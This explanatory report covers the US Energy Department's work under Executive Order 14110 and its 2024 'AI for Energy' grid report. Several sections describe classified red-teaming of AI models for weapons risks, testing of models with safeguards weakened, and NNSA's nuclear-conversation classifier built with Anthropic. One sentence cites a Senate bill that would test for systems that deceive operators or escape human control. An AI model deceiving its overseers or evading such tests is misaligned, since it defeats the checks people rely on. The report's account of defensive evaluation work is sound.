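# The US Department of Energy's tasks under Executive Order 14110 and its 2024 report "AI for Energy"

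## What the order asked the Department of Energy to do

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development and use of artificial intelligence (AI), on 30 October 2023, and President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024) counts more than 100 specific actions in the order, across more than 50 federal bodies. The US Department of Energy (DOE) had a part in at least 15 tasks. Some required DOE to find out whether AI models could help someone build a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon or attack the power supply. Others concerned the use of AI in science and in running the electric grid. The grid work led to a public report in April 2024, *AI for Energy: Opportunities for a Modern Grid and Clean Energy Economy* (Department of Energy, 2024; "the grid report"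 below).

### The department and its laboratories

Most of DOE's budget is for defence, which accounted for $30.96 billion of the $47.82 billion that Congress gave the department for 2023, according to its *FY 2025 Budget in Brief* (2024). Most of the defence money goes to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of DOE that maintains the country's nuclear weapons and works to prevent their spread. DOE also has 17 national laboratories, several of which date back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

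The laboratories are the main reason an energy department received AI work. Simulating a nuclear explosion, a climate or a new material takes very large computers, and DOE has bought and helped to design such machines for decades. Helena Fu, who coordinated the department's AI work, told the Senate's energy committee in September 2024 that the laboratories had over 40,000 staff and that DOE operated the two fastest supercomputers in the world and was installing a third (*Testimony of Helena Fu*, 2024). She also said that DOE had worked with industry, through its Exascale Computing Project, on critical components of the chips that power the leading AI models. The project's machines drew less than 20 megawatts, a tenth of what experts had projected at the start. Fu was also seeking the committee's support for a new AI programme, so her account is partly meant to persuade.

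DOE received the safety tasks because of its expertise and responsibilities, not its computers. NNSA's staff know the weapons secrets needed to check a model's answers, and DOE is the federal agency responsible for managing risks to the energy sector. Its Office of Cybersecurity, Energy Security, and Emergency Response (CESER) does much of that risk management.

### What an executive order can compel

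An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. It binds departments such as DOE, whose heads the president can dismiss, and it rests on powers the president already has under the Constitution or an act of Congress. It cannot provide new funding, because the Constitution leaves spending to Congress, and it cannot by itself put duties on private companies. To require AI developers to report on their most powerful models, Biden relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act. The order excludes independent regulators from its definition of "agency" and only encourages them to act. DOE's part of the order directs the Secretary of Energy to consult one of these regulators, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

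Section 13 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required agencies to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations". It also gave nobody a right to enforce the order in court, so a company or citizen could not sue DOE for missing a deadline.

An appropriation is a law in which Congress lets an agency spend a given sum for a given purpose. "Available appropriations" means money that Congress has already granted and that DOE may lawfully spend on the task. The phrase also appears in two of DOE's own clauses. Section 4.1(b) required the secretary to develop a plan for AI evaluation tools and testbeds (facilities for rigorous, repeatable testing) regardless of funding, but to implement it only as far as the law and available appropriations allowed. In section 5.2(b), on training researchers, the funding condition covers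 the whole programme.

DOE had little new money in 2024. The budget it published that March put its funding for the year, under a stopgap law, at an annual rate of $47.97 billion, barely above the 2023 figure. The order's wording suits a tight budget. Section 4.1(b) twice directs DOE to use existing solutions, and section 5.2(b) directs it to "enhance existing successful training programs", which is cheaper than starting new ones.

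### The tasks, clause by clause

The order sets most deadlines as a number of days from 30 October 2023. The table gives them as calendar dates.

| Clause | Task | Deadline | DOE's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1(a) | Guidelines for safe AI and for red-teaming (adversarial testing), with testing environments | 26 July 2024 | Coordinates; Commerce leads, through its standards institute |
| 4.1(b) | Plan for tools and testbeds to evaluate AI models for nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure and energy-security threats; model guardrails | 26 July 2024 | Leads |
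| 4.2(b) | Definition of the models and computing clusters that companies must report | 28 January 2024 | Consulted; Commerce leads |
| 4.3(a)(i) | Assessment of the risks of AI in critical infrastructure | 28 January 2024, then yearly | Assesses the energy sector and reports to Homeland Security |
| 4.4(a)(i) | Evaluation of AI misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats | 27 April 2024 | Consulted; Homeland Security leads |
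| 4.4(b)(i) | Framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA | 27 April 2024 | Consulted; White House science office leads |
| 4.7(a) | Guidelines for security reviews before the release of federal data | 26 July 2024 | Consulted; Chief Data Officer Council leads |
| 5.2(b) | Pilot programme with the goal of training 500 new researchers by 2025 | 27 February 2024 | Leads, with the National Science Foundation |
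| 5.2(g)(i) | Public report on AI and the electric grid | 27 April 2024 | Leads |
| 5.2(g)(ii) | Tools for building foundation models (broadly trained, adaptable AI models) for science and for permitting | 27 April 2024 | Leads |
| 5.2(g)(iii) | Collaboration on AI tools against climate risks | 27 April 2024 | Leads |
| 5.2(g)(iv) | Wider partnerships to use DOE's computers and testbeds | 27 April 2024 | Leads |
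| 5.2(g)(v) | Office to coordinate AI and other emerging technologies | 27 April 2024 | Leads |
| 9(c)(i) | Research network on privacy technology | 27 February 2024 | Collaborates; National Science Foundation leads |
| 11(c)(ii) | Global AI Research Agenda | 29 October 2024 | Collaborates; State Department and the US Agency for International Development lead |

The date for section 4.2(b) comes from Harris and Jaikaran, since the clause sets none. Under that section, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations until the Secretary of Commerce chose a different definition. Harris and Jaikaran cited researchers who said this was more computing than had been used to train any model then in existence.

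DOE led only section 4.1(b) of the order's safety work and the assessment of its own sector. For the rest of the safety work, it provided expertise to other departments, which issued the results. Nearly everything else it led falls under section 5.2, "Promoting Innovation".

The White House reported that agencies met every deadline. Its fact sheet for the 180-day mark, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), listed the 90-, 120-, 150- and 180-day actions as complete and on time. Six months later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported the same for every action due in the first year, more than one hundred in all. The agencies were reporting on their own work, and some of the tasks were hard to fail. Section 5.2(g)(iii) required DOE to "collaborate, as appropriate" with companies and universities, and section 5.2(g)(iv) required it to "take steps to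 expand partnerships", but neither set a quantity.

DOE presented its results on Monday 29 April 2024, the first working day after the deadline of Saturday 27 April. Besides the grid report, its announcement, *DOE Announces New Actions to Enhance America's Global Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), listed a website of DOE's AI tools and foundation models, $13 million for software to speed up permits, and research funding for scientific foundation models.

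### The Office of Critical and Emerging Technologies

Section 5.2(g)(v) called for a new office, and DOE created it within about six weeks of the order, more than four months before the deadline. Taylor (2023), in *DOE Launches Critical and Emerging Technology Office*, reported that it opened in December 2023. Its director, Fu, was also DOE's chief artificial intelligence officer, another post the order required. The office covered biotechnology, quantum computing and semiconductors as well as AI. It owned no laboratories or supercomputers, but its staff coordinated the people who did, dealt with industry and other agencies, and published the grid report.

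The office had no budget line of its own. The Department of Energy's *FY 2025 Congressional Justification* (2024), sent to Congress in March 2024, included a chapter on the office, but the enacted amounts for both 2024 and 2025 were zero, according to the department's *Critical and Emerging Technology* (2025). DOE presumably paid the staff out of other accounts. The 2025 document is a budget request from the Trump administration, which had revoked the order but still asked for $2 million and six employees to continue the office's coordinating function. The law firm Mintz's *DOE Organization Update* (2025) includes a chart dated 30 May 2025, four months after the revocation, that still shows the office and its director.

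DOE renamed the office in a wider reorganisation on 20 November 2025. *DOE Creates New Fusion Office as Part of Major Reorganization* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that it became the Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps and that DOE set up a separate Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. Reporters could not at first tell where the old office's work had gone. FedScoop's *Energy restructure includes fusion, AI and quantum offices* suggested that the AI and quantum office might have taken over some of it, but DOE did not answer the outlet's questions. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) also reported the renaming, and said the AI and quantum office would lead DOE's development of supercomputers and AI. The reorganisation left NNSA largely unchanged.

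In DOE's 2027 budget request, *Office of Strategy and Technology Roadmaps*, the renamed office has primary responsibility for coordinating AI, quantum and other emerging technologies across the department and the 17 laboratories. The wording is almost the same as before. The office's accounting code still contains its old initials, CET, and its director is also deputy chief AI officer. DOE requested $3 million and eight employees for the office, after enacted funding for 2026 was again zero.

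### The training pilot and the privacy network

Section 5.2(b) is the only one of DOE's tasks with a numerical target, which is hard to check. DOE and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, built the pilot out of existing programmes. AIwire (2024) reported on it at the start of March 2024, just after the deadline. The pilot's public web portal, the Department of Energy's *Supercharging America's AI Workforce*, linked to internships, fellowships and courses for everyone from schoolchildren to working scientists.

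According to the portal, the pilot will train "more than 500 new researchers at all career stages" by 2025. *Research and Teach AI*, a page on the government's AI website, says the same. Neither gives the number of people trained so far, and Fu gave no figure when mentioning the training to the Senate. Counting them would also require a rule for distinguishing the pilot's trainees from people the laboratories would have taught anyway, and the order contains none. DOE estimated that its laboratories had introduced hundreds of thousands of students and teachers to basic AI over the decades, so without such a rule almost any year's intake could supply the 500.

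The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches Genesis Mission Graduate Fellowship to Advance American Scientific Leadership* (2026) announces a fellowship that offers graduate students training and research at the national laboratories and with industry. The fellowship is part of the Genesis Mission, the AI programme for science that Trump assigned to DOE in a later executive order.

Section 9(c)(i) told NSF, in collaboration with DOE, to fund a "Research Coordination Network" in which privacy researchers could share work and develop standards. The two agencies set it up in February 2024. The network focused on privacy-enhancing technologies, such as federated learning, in which several institutions train one model together without pooling their data, and encryption that lets a computer process data without decrypting it. DOE could use these methods in its own research, and that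 April it advertised funding for privacy-preserving training of scientific AI models.

DOE and NSF collaborated on the Global AI Research Agenda, which the State Department published on 23 September 2024, according to the consultancy ML Strategies. That was five weeks before the deadline.

### The revocation and what outlived it

Axios' *Biden administration hits AI executive order deadlines* (July 2024) predicted that a new Trump administration would have a much harder time repealing the order if agencies finished most of its tasks first. Trump cancelled it on his first day in office, in one line of a long list of Biden's orders. That line is section 2(ggg) of Executive Order 14148, according to notes to the United States Code reproduced by CustomsMobile.

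Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which set out the replacement policy. BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Successfully Complete Actions Under President Biden's AI Executive Order* attributes the revocation to this second order, but Trump had already revoked Biden's order by then. Order 14179 required Trump's advisers to review the actions agencies had taken under the old order, and required agencies to suspend, revise or rescind those that conflicted with the new policy.

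The revocation ended DOE's remaining duties under the order, including a yearly assessment for Homeland Security of AI risks to the energy sector. Section 4.7(b) had also required every agency to review its data for material that could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Harris and Jaikaran had put the deadline for that review at 22 January 2025, two days after the order was revoked.

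Axios had a point about finished work. A published DOE report stays published unless officials withdraw it, although they can ignore it. Revoking the order did not close the coordinating office either, because a secretary can keep, rename or close such an office under the department's ordinary powers.

An administration can change the emphasis of a programme that Congress has written into law, but only Congress can abolish it. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 (GovInfo) requires the Secretary of Energy to run an AI research programme that includes work on the safety and robustness of AI systems and access to the laboratories' supercomputers. Some work that began under the order also continued after it was revoked. NSF launched a pilot of a shared national AI research resource in 2024, on Biden's instructions, and a year after the revocation the House Science Committee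 (2026) still described the pilot's purpose in the present tense.

The limit on money applies to Trump's orders too. One year into the Genesis Mission, its director, DOE under secretary for science Darío Gil, had spent months making the case to Congress for more funding, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*.

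## Testing AI models for nuclear, chemical and biological dangers

Section 4.1(b), on tools and testbeds for evaluating AI models, is five sentences long but gave DOE several duties, some of them hard to carry out.

### The wording of section 4.1(b)

The tools had to measure whether a model can "generate outputs that may represent" threats or hazards in six areas: nuclear, nonproliferation, biological, chemical, critical infrastructure and energy security. The order defines only critical infrastructure, by pointing to an earlier law. Nonproliferation usually means keeping nuclear weapons from countries and groups that lack them, so a model could be dangerous in this area without describing a weapon, for instance by helping a buyer evade export controls. The word "hazards" seems to extend the task beyond deliberate misuse to accidents, such as one caused by bad advice to a power plant operator.

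The tools also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems can do. A test designed only for current models quickly goes out of date, and if those models all fail every question, evaluators cannot tell how close the next one is to passing. The order does not specify a method for assessing future capabilities. One option is to remove a model's refusals or give it extra training in the subject before testing it, which gives some idea of what a later model or a determined user could achieve.

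DOE had to do this work "solely for the purposes of guarding against these threats". To test a model for biological or chemical danger, testers write down what a dangerous answer would contain, and another country could mistake these descriptions for weapons research, which treaties forbid. President Biden's national security memorandum on AI of 24 October 2024 (reproduced by the American Presidency Project) later called for safeguards so that nobody would mistake the tests for "offensive capability development".

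DOE also had to develop guardrails, but it did not own the commercial models and the order gave it no power to alter them, so companies could decide whether to adopt the guardrails it designed. DOE was instructed to use existing solutions, and it could borrow tests from companies and outside evaluators. But none of them could lawfully hold a test based on weapons secrets, so DOE could not borrow tests of that kind.

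### Two meanings of "testbed"

In section 4.1(b), a testbed is a place to examine AI models. The order's general definition of "testbed" calls for "transparent" testing, which a classified facility can offer only to people with clearance.

Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, also has a facility called the AI Testbed, but it tests hardware. It gives researchers access to new kinds of AI chip so that they can find out how well the chips run scientific programs. It does not test whether chatbots can give users dangerous information about weapons.

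A newer DOE facility tests how vulnerable AI models are to attack, whereas Section 4.1(b) was mainly about how attackers could use them. The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes the Mjölnir AI Testbed, which opened to utilities, grid operators and their suppliers in April 2026. Users upload a model that helps to plan or run the power system, and the platform attacks it to measure how likely it is to behave unsafely, leak private data or keep working when something fails.

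### How the agencies divided the work

The Department of Energy's 29 April 2024 list of its actions under the order included no tests of models for nuclear, chemical or biological dangers. The White House claimed that agencies met every first-year deadline, which would include the 26 July 2024 deadline for the plan required by section 4.1(b). Later agreements and instructions contain more detail about the testing.

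Homeland Security had a related task under section 4.4(a)(i). It had to consult DOE's experts and evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop CBRN weapons, especially biological ones. It also had to report to the president on which types of model might present such risks, and recommend rules for training, releasing and using them. The White House's claim would cover this report too.

The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024), fully signed on 22 August, divided the testing between DOE and the Commerce Department. Commerce acted through the US AI Safety Institute, which it had set up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to test advanced models. The October memorandum confirmed most of this division and assigned classified testing for cyberattacks to the National Security Agency (NSA).

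| Danger | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | DOE leads | DOE leads, through NNSA |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads; DOE also tests | DOE tests; DOE, Homeland Security and Commerce plan future tests |
| Cyberattacks | Commerce leads | NSA |
| Autonomy and loss of human control | Commerce leads | No agency named |

The agreement did not name a lead for critical infrastructure or energy security, two of the six areas in section 4.1(b), although the Department of Energy mentioned both when announcing it. The agreement created no legal obligations and transferred no money. It runs for five years, but either side can leave with 30 days' notice.

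The October memorandum was more demanding. NNSA had 120 days to seek the ability to test models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks. By day 180, DOE had to be able to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model at a suitable level of classification. By day 270, and every year after that, DOE had to send the president its findings, any recommended corrective action and a statement on whether its methods were good enough. For classified testing of chemical and biological dangers, the memorandum required only a plan for future tests and a DOE pilot project to provide expertise and facilities. It assigned the unclassified testing to the AI Safety Institute, which had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two advanced models before their release. These were to include tests of whether the models could speed up the development of chemical or biological weapons.

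On 20 November 2024 the AI Safety Institute set up a taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) to coordinate the agencies. The Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024) lists ten of DOE's 17 laboratories among the taskforce's first members, along with the Defense Department, Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to develop tests and run red-teaming exercises together.

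### How a nuclear test works when the answers are secret

An AI company can test its model for many dangers by asking it questions and checking the answers, but it has no answer key for questions about nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is "restricted data", which is classified because of its subject, no matter who writes it. Employees who wrote an accurate answer key could therefore be creating classified material.

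The 2024 agreement and the memorandum describe most of the alternative. Commerce negotiates with the company for access to its model. Staff then need to run the model on a system where they may enter classified questions, because the company could read anything they typed into its public service. The memorandum therefore required NNSA to maintain classified and unclassified testing systems, and the technical and legal means to move models into them quickly. The company also takes a risk by providing a copy of its model, which may be its most valuable property.

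People who write the questions need a security clearance and a "need to know", meaning their work requires that specific information. In practice, they are specialists from NNSA and its laboratories. The memorandum called for automated tests, which evaluators can repeat on each new model, and for a way for human red-teamers, who can follow up on partial answers, to question the model directly. NNSA had to test models both largely unmodified and, where appropriate, with extra training or other changes that might improve their performance.

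Graders need the same clearances. They have to know the secret facts to tell whether a fluent answer is correct, and what is already public to tell whether a correct answer goes beyond a public textbook. Software can do part of the grading if the answer key stays inside the classified system.

DOE had 30 days to share the results with the AI Safety Institute, and the agreement allowed DOE to brief Commerce staff on classified conclusions if they had the clearance and the need to know. The company can usually learn less, because even telling it that a particular answer was right could confirm a secret. Evaluators can give it a general judgement or unclassified advice.

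### NNSA and Anthropic

NNSA was already testing Anthropic's Claude models before the agreement with Commerce. According to Anthropic, the two became partners in April 2024, and NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) quotes an official who called testing for outputs that could represent nuclear or radiological risks a "national security imperative", which is close to the language of section 4.1(b).

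Anthropic's account of the partnership includes no findings from the red-teaming, but it explains the guardrail that resulted. NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, at a security classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to see it. The staff turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and benign.

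NNSA could not share its secrets to check the classifier, and Anthropic did not want to provide its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

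The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. Every error was therefore a missed harmful prompt. Since these misses were 5.2% of the harmful prompts but 3.8% of the total, about 73% of the prompts must have been harmful. In a set of 300, that leaves only about 80 benign ones. With no false alarms in 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4% at the usual 95% confidence level.

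That uncertainty matters because most real conversations about nuclear subjects are innocent. If, for example, one in 1,000 were dangerous and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, more than nine in ten of its flags would be false. When Anthropic began running the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, news from the Middle East had prompted users to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A further step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless.

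The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red-teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the results on artificial prompts, which Anthropic had used both to refine and to test the classifier, but Anthropic did not say how many prompts the red-teamers had tried. Anthropic has offered the method to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The classifier is the kind of guardrail section 4.1(b) called for, though work on it began only after the order was revoked.

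### Testing after the revocation

Trump revoked the order in January 2025 but left Biden's memorandum in place for another 16 months. The memorandum's first deadline for testing AI models for nuclear dangers was 21 February 2025, a month after he took office, so his administration inherited all of this work.

According to the House Science Committee, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The administration's *AI Action Plan*, published that July, kept the goal of evaluating advanced models for national security risks. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that CAISI would lead these evaluations in coordination with agencies that specialise in cyber and CBRN risks. According to Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*,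 DOE was to help assess the security implications of advanced AI projects abroad.

CAISI signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with weakened safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified settings. The TRAINS taskforce was still bringing in experts from other agencies. NIST did not say how many of the evaluations covered nuclear, chemical or biological risks, or how many involved DOE.

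Trump issued two directives on AI and security in June 2026. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interpreted them as a turn towards caution after a relatively hands-off start. Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) created a classified process for measuring what models can do in cyberattacks. The director of NSA decides which models are capable enough to be "covered". Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing a covered model with other trusted partners. The order expressly rules out a compulsory licence. It does not name DOE or cover weapons.

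The other directive, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), replaced Biden's memorandum. Its public text omits NNSA's duty to test models for nuclear risks, the 30-day limit and the yearly report to the president. It instead requires DOE to help form partnerships with willing companies to protect their technology from theft and copying, which may include joint red-teaming exercises. DOE must also develop AI for national security missions through the Genesis Mission. The memorandum called for a classified annex within 90 days, which could contain instructions on testing models for nuclear risks. NNSA can still test models under its ordinary powers when a company agrees.

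A Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would make the testing compulsory and put DOE in charge. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it on 29 September 2025. It would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold Biden's order had used for reporting. Developers would have to join a DOE evaluation programme and hand over code, training data and the model on request. Anyone who released a covered system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

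DOE would have 90 days to start the programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Besides the use of AI for weapons, evaluators would look for systems that deceive their operators or escape human control, and for serious harm to civil liberties and labour markets. DOE would also have to give Congress options for overseeing the most advanced AI, potentially including nationalisation. LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a page that tracks the bill, lists no action since the day the bill was introduced and referred to the Senate Commerce Committee.

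### The case for and against DOE as evaluator

DOE's claim to the testing role is strongest for nuclear weapons. NNSA and its laboratories have the classified knowledge, cleared staff and computers needed for the work. The *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 bill, cites NNSA's programme for maintaining the nuclear stockpile, which relies heavily on simulation. Commerce would have to build this expertise from scratch or borrow it from DOE. DOE's advantage is smaller for chemical and biological weapons, because other agencies also have experts and much of the testing can be unclassified. Its weapons expertise has little bearing on the labour market effects covered in the Hawley and Blumenthal bill.

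Secrecy makes it difficult for outsiders to judge the quality of the tests. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu raises this problem about NSA's new role, arguing that when one agency both sets a standard and applies it, nobody outside can catch its errors. The same would be true of NNSA if it wrote, ran and graded its own tests. The questions cannot be published, but outsiders with security clearances could review them. Liu recommends independent research centres that already work for the government, and the Senate bill calls for independent assessments where feasible. Biden's memorandum relied on a weaker check, DOE's own reports on whether its methods were adequate.

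Two departments testing the same models could also duplicate each other's work and burden the companies. The 2024 agreement addressed much of the problem by making Commerce the negotiator and dividing the subjects between the departments. Chemical and biological testing still overlaps, but some overlap is useful because unclassified tests can miss dangers that classified ones would reveal.

Most of this testing depends on the companies' consent. Even Biden's order only required developers of the most powerful models to report the results of their own red-teaming, and gave DOE no right to examine a model. A company that expected a bad result could refuse or delay. But companies have a reason to cooperate on nuclear risks, because they cannot lawfully do the full test themselves. DOE also needs no permission to test models that anyone can download. For closed models, only a law such as the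 Senate bill would make testing mandatory.

DOE has reasons to want AI to succeed, and its evaluators might hesitate to report a serious problem in a model the department relies on. OpenAI has an agreement with the department to share information and develop joint projects. Anthropic has proposed wider use of Claude across the laboratories, and cites the nuclear classifier as an example of its past work with DOE. The Atomic Energy Commission, one of DOE's predecessors, had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. NNSA's partial independence within DOE offers some protection, but its administrator still reports to the Secretary of Energy, who is also responsible for the Genesis Mission.

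## What the April 2024 report says AI can do for the electric grid

DOE's interest in promoting AI is clearest in the grid report, which section 5.2(g)(i) of the order required. Keith Benes, Joshua Porterfield and Charles Yang wrote it with contributions from four national laboratories, drawing on workshops and public comments. DOE had also joined listening sessions held by the White House science office and asked for outside views on how AI could improve grid planning, permitting and security.

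The December 2024 slides *Enhancing NEPA Practice with AI* (Benes, 2024) contrast the April report's near-term uses with the ten-year challenges in the laboratories' energy report, which came out the same day as the April report. Benes was a senior adviser in DOE's Office of Policy, which had started a project on AI for permits in 2023, so the April report's account of that project partly describes his office's work.

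The report served the Biden administration's goal of 100% clean electricity by 2035. Meeting that goal would require increasing the country's generating capacity from about 1,150 gigawatts (GW) to between 3,000 and 3,500 GW. A large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. The increase is partly because wind and solar farms usually produce well below their full capacity, so replacing a gas plant takes more than an equal capacity of solar panels.

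E&E News' *DOE outlines how AI will shape the grid* called "AI for Energy" DOE's first major report on AI. Latitude Media's *AI for the grid has potential, DOE says* (2024) described it as "sweeping" and noted its suggested guardrails. But the report mostly lists possibilities and seldom measures a benefit, so most evidence on whether its ideas work comes from later sources.

### Planning a larger grid

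Some of the report's proposals would let existing power lines carry more power. Heat limits how much power most lines can carry, because current warms the metal, which expands and makes the line sag towards the trees and the ground. Utilities have usually set a fixed limit that assumes hot weather and little wind, but a line can safely carry more on a cool, windy day. Dynamic line rating replaces the fixed limit with one that changes with the weather. Operators schedule power plants hours ahead, so they need to know the limit in advance, and AI can help by forecasting temperature and wind along the line. The forecast has to be right for the stretch with the least cooling, because that stretch sets the limit for the whole line.

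Topology optimization changes how the lines connect to each other. Electricity spreads over every available path, with more of it taking the easier ones, so one line can overload while neighbouring lines have spare capacity. Opening or closing a switch redirects some of the flow. Choosing which switches to use is difficult because just 20 of them have more than a million possible combinations of settings. An AI model can suggest a few promising combinations, and ordinary power-flow software can check them before an operator acts.

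The report also proposes using AI for the interconnection queue, the list of power projects waiting for permission to connect to the grid. The queue held more than 10,000 projects totaling about 2,000 GW, roughly as much capacity as the clean-electricity goal would have added. Before a solar farm or battery connects, engineers simulate the grid with the project in place to see whether any equipment would overload. If a developer then drops a project, the engineers may have to repeat the studies for projects behind it in the queue.

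A surrogate model could shorten this work. Engineers train it on the results of many full simulations until it can estimate the result of a new one in a fraction of the time. They can then use it to find the cases that come close to a limit, and run the full simulation only on those. Surrogates are least reliable when the grid differs from their training data, which is a problem if the mix of power plants is changing quickly. They also don't shorten delays that have other causes, such as disputes over who pays for new equipment.

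### Why storms defeat present software

Grid operators plan for the loss of any single important piece of equipment, such as a line or a transformer. The grid report gives a figure of 50,000 assets, so checking each failure on its own means 50,000 cases. Those assets form about 1.25 billion possible pairs (50,000 × 49,999 ÷ 2), a number the report does not give.

Suppose each simulation takes a hundredth of a second. One processor could simulate all the single failures in about eight minutes, but the pairs would take 145 days. A thousand processors could simulate the pairs in three and a half hours, but groups of three would take more than six years. A bad storm can bring down dozens of lines in a night. Engineers therefore have to choose a small number of multiple failures to study, and a storm may cause a combination they haven't studied.

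With a surrogate a thousand times faster than the simulation, the same thousand processors could check all groups of three in a few days, but groups of four would still take more than 80 years. AI may help more by narrowing down which combinations to test. Most of the 1.25 billion pairs will never fail together, but lines in the path of the same storm often will. A model trained on weather, terrain and past outages could estimate which assets a particular storm is likely to damage, and a surrogate could then test several thousand plausible combinations. Severe storms matter most, but they are rare, so the model would have few examples to learn from.

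### Running the grid, and the other sectors

Supply and demand on the grid have to match at every moment, so operators keep spare capacity ready in case a forecast is wrong. An operator that expects 10,000 megawatts of wind power and allows for a 10% error needs 1,000 megawatts in reserve. If AI cut the error to 8%, the reserve could fall by 200 megawatts, saving fuel and money. Forecasting is one of the easier uses of AI to evaluate, because operators can check each forecast within hours.

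Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings, such as a transformer's temperature or the gases dissolved in its oil, to look for signs of a coming failure. Crews can then repair equipment when it needs work instead of on a fixed schedule. Because failures are rare, many of the crews' visits could be for false alarms.

Utilities that buy such tools cannot count on the savings. *Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a guide for grid operators, cites industry data in which 95% of organisations reported little or no measurable return on their AI investments. The figure covers many sectors, so it does not show that grid tools fail.

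The report's chapter on other sectors covers transport, buildings, industry and agriculture, all of which had to cut emissions for the country to reach net zero. For example, AI can help plan charging networks for electric vehicles by modeling where and when people drive. The choice of charger sites affects which local power lines need reinforcing. E&E News also mentioned that AI can help identify materials for laboratories to test for use in advanced nuclear power and energy storage.

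### Permitting and the PermitAI pilot

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions, such as approving a power line across public land. An environmental impact statement is the longest form of review. An environmental assessment is shorter, and a categorical exclusion covers types of action that normally have no significant effect.

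The grid report suggests using AI to extract data from old reviews, so that analysts can look up, for example, what an earlier study reported about wildlife near a new project. Software could also check whether an application is complete before officials start work on it. The report also proposes an assistant that uses retrieval, which means searching for relevant passages and giving them to a language model along with the user's question. The user can then check the answer against the source. *Benchmarking LLMs for Environmental Review and Permitting* (2024), from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, found that all the models tested did best when given the passage that held the answer, so the quality of such an assistant depends largely on how well it searches.

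DOE was already trying these ideas in a three-year pilot at PNNL, first called PolicyAI and then PermitAI. According to the Tri-Cities Area Journal of Business article *PNNL scientists use AI for faster energy-related project permitting*, the prototype received $300,000. It was part of VoltAIc, DOE's $13 million initiative for siting and permitting clean energy projects. By March 2025, Horawalavithana (2025), who leads the PermitAI research, was describing VoltAIc as a $20 million initiative supported by the Permitting Council, a federal body that coordinates permits for large projects.

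The pilot's first public dataset, released in June 2024, had about 28,000 documents, and about 30 DOE staff were testing the tools that December, according to Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (2024). *PermitAI*, the laboratory's later slides on the project, reports a total of 140,000 documents and about 750 testers, along with the following results.

| Tool | Purpose | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
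| SearchNEPA and ChatNEPA | Find old reviews and answer questions about them | Research about 50% more efficient |
| CommentNEPA | Separates, summarises and sorts public comments | 94% less time on average; more than 2,500 comments an hour |
| WriteNEPA | Drafts parts of a review | Up to about 15% less drafting time per section, in a test of general coding agents |
| EngageNEPA | Lists opportunities for the public to comment | None yet; federal staff are testing it |

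The 50% and 94% figures appear under the heading of feedback from test users, with no explanation of how the team measured them. They also cover only single steps of a review, and an agency that sorts its comments quickly still has to answer them.

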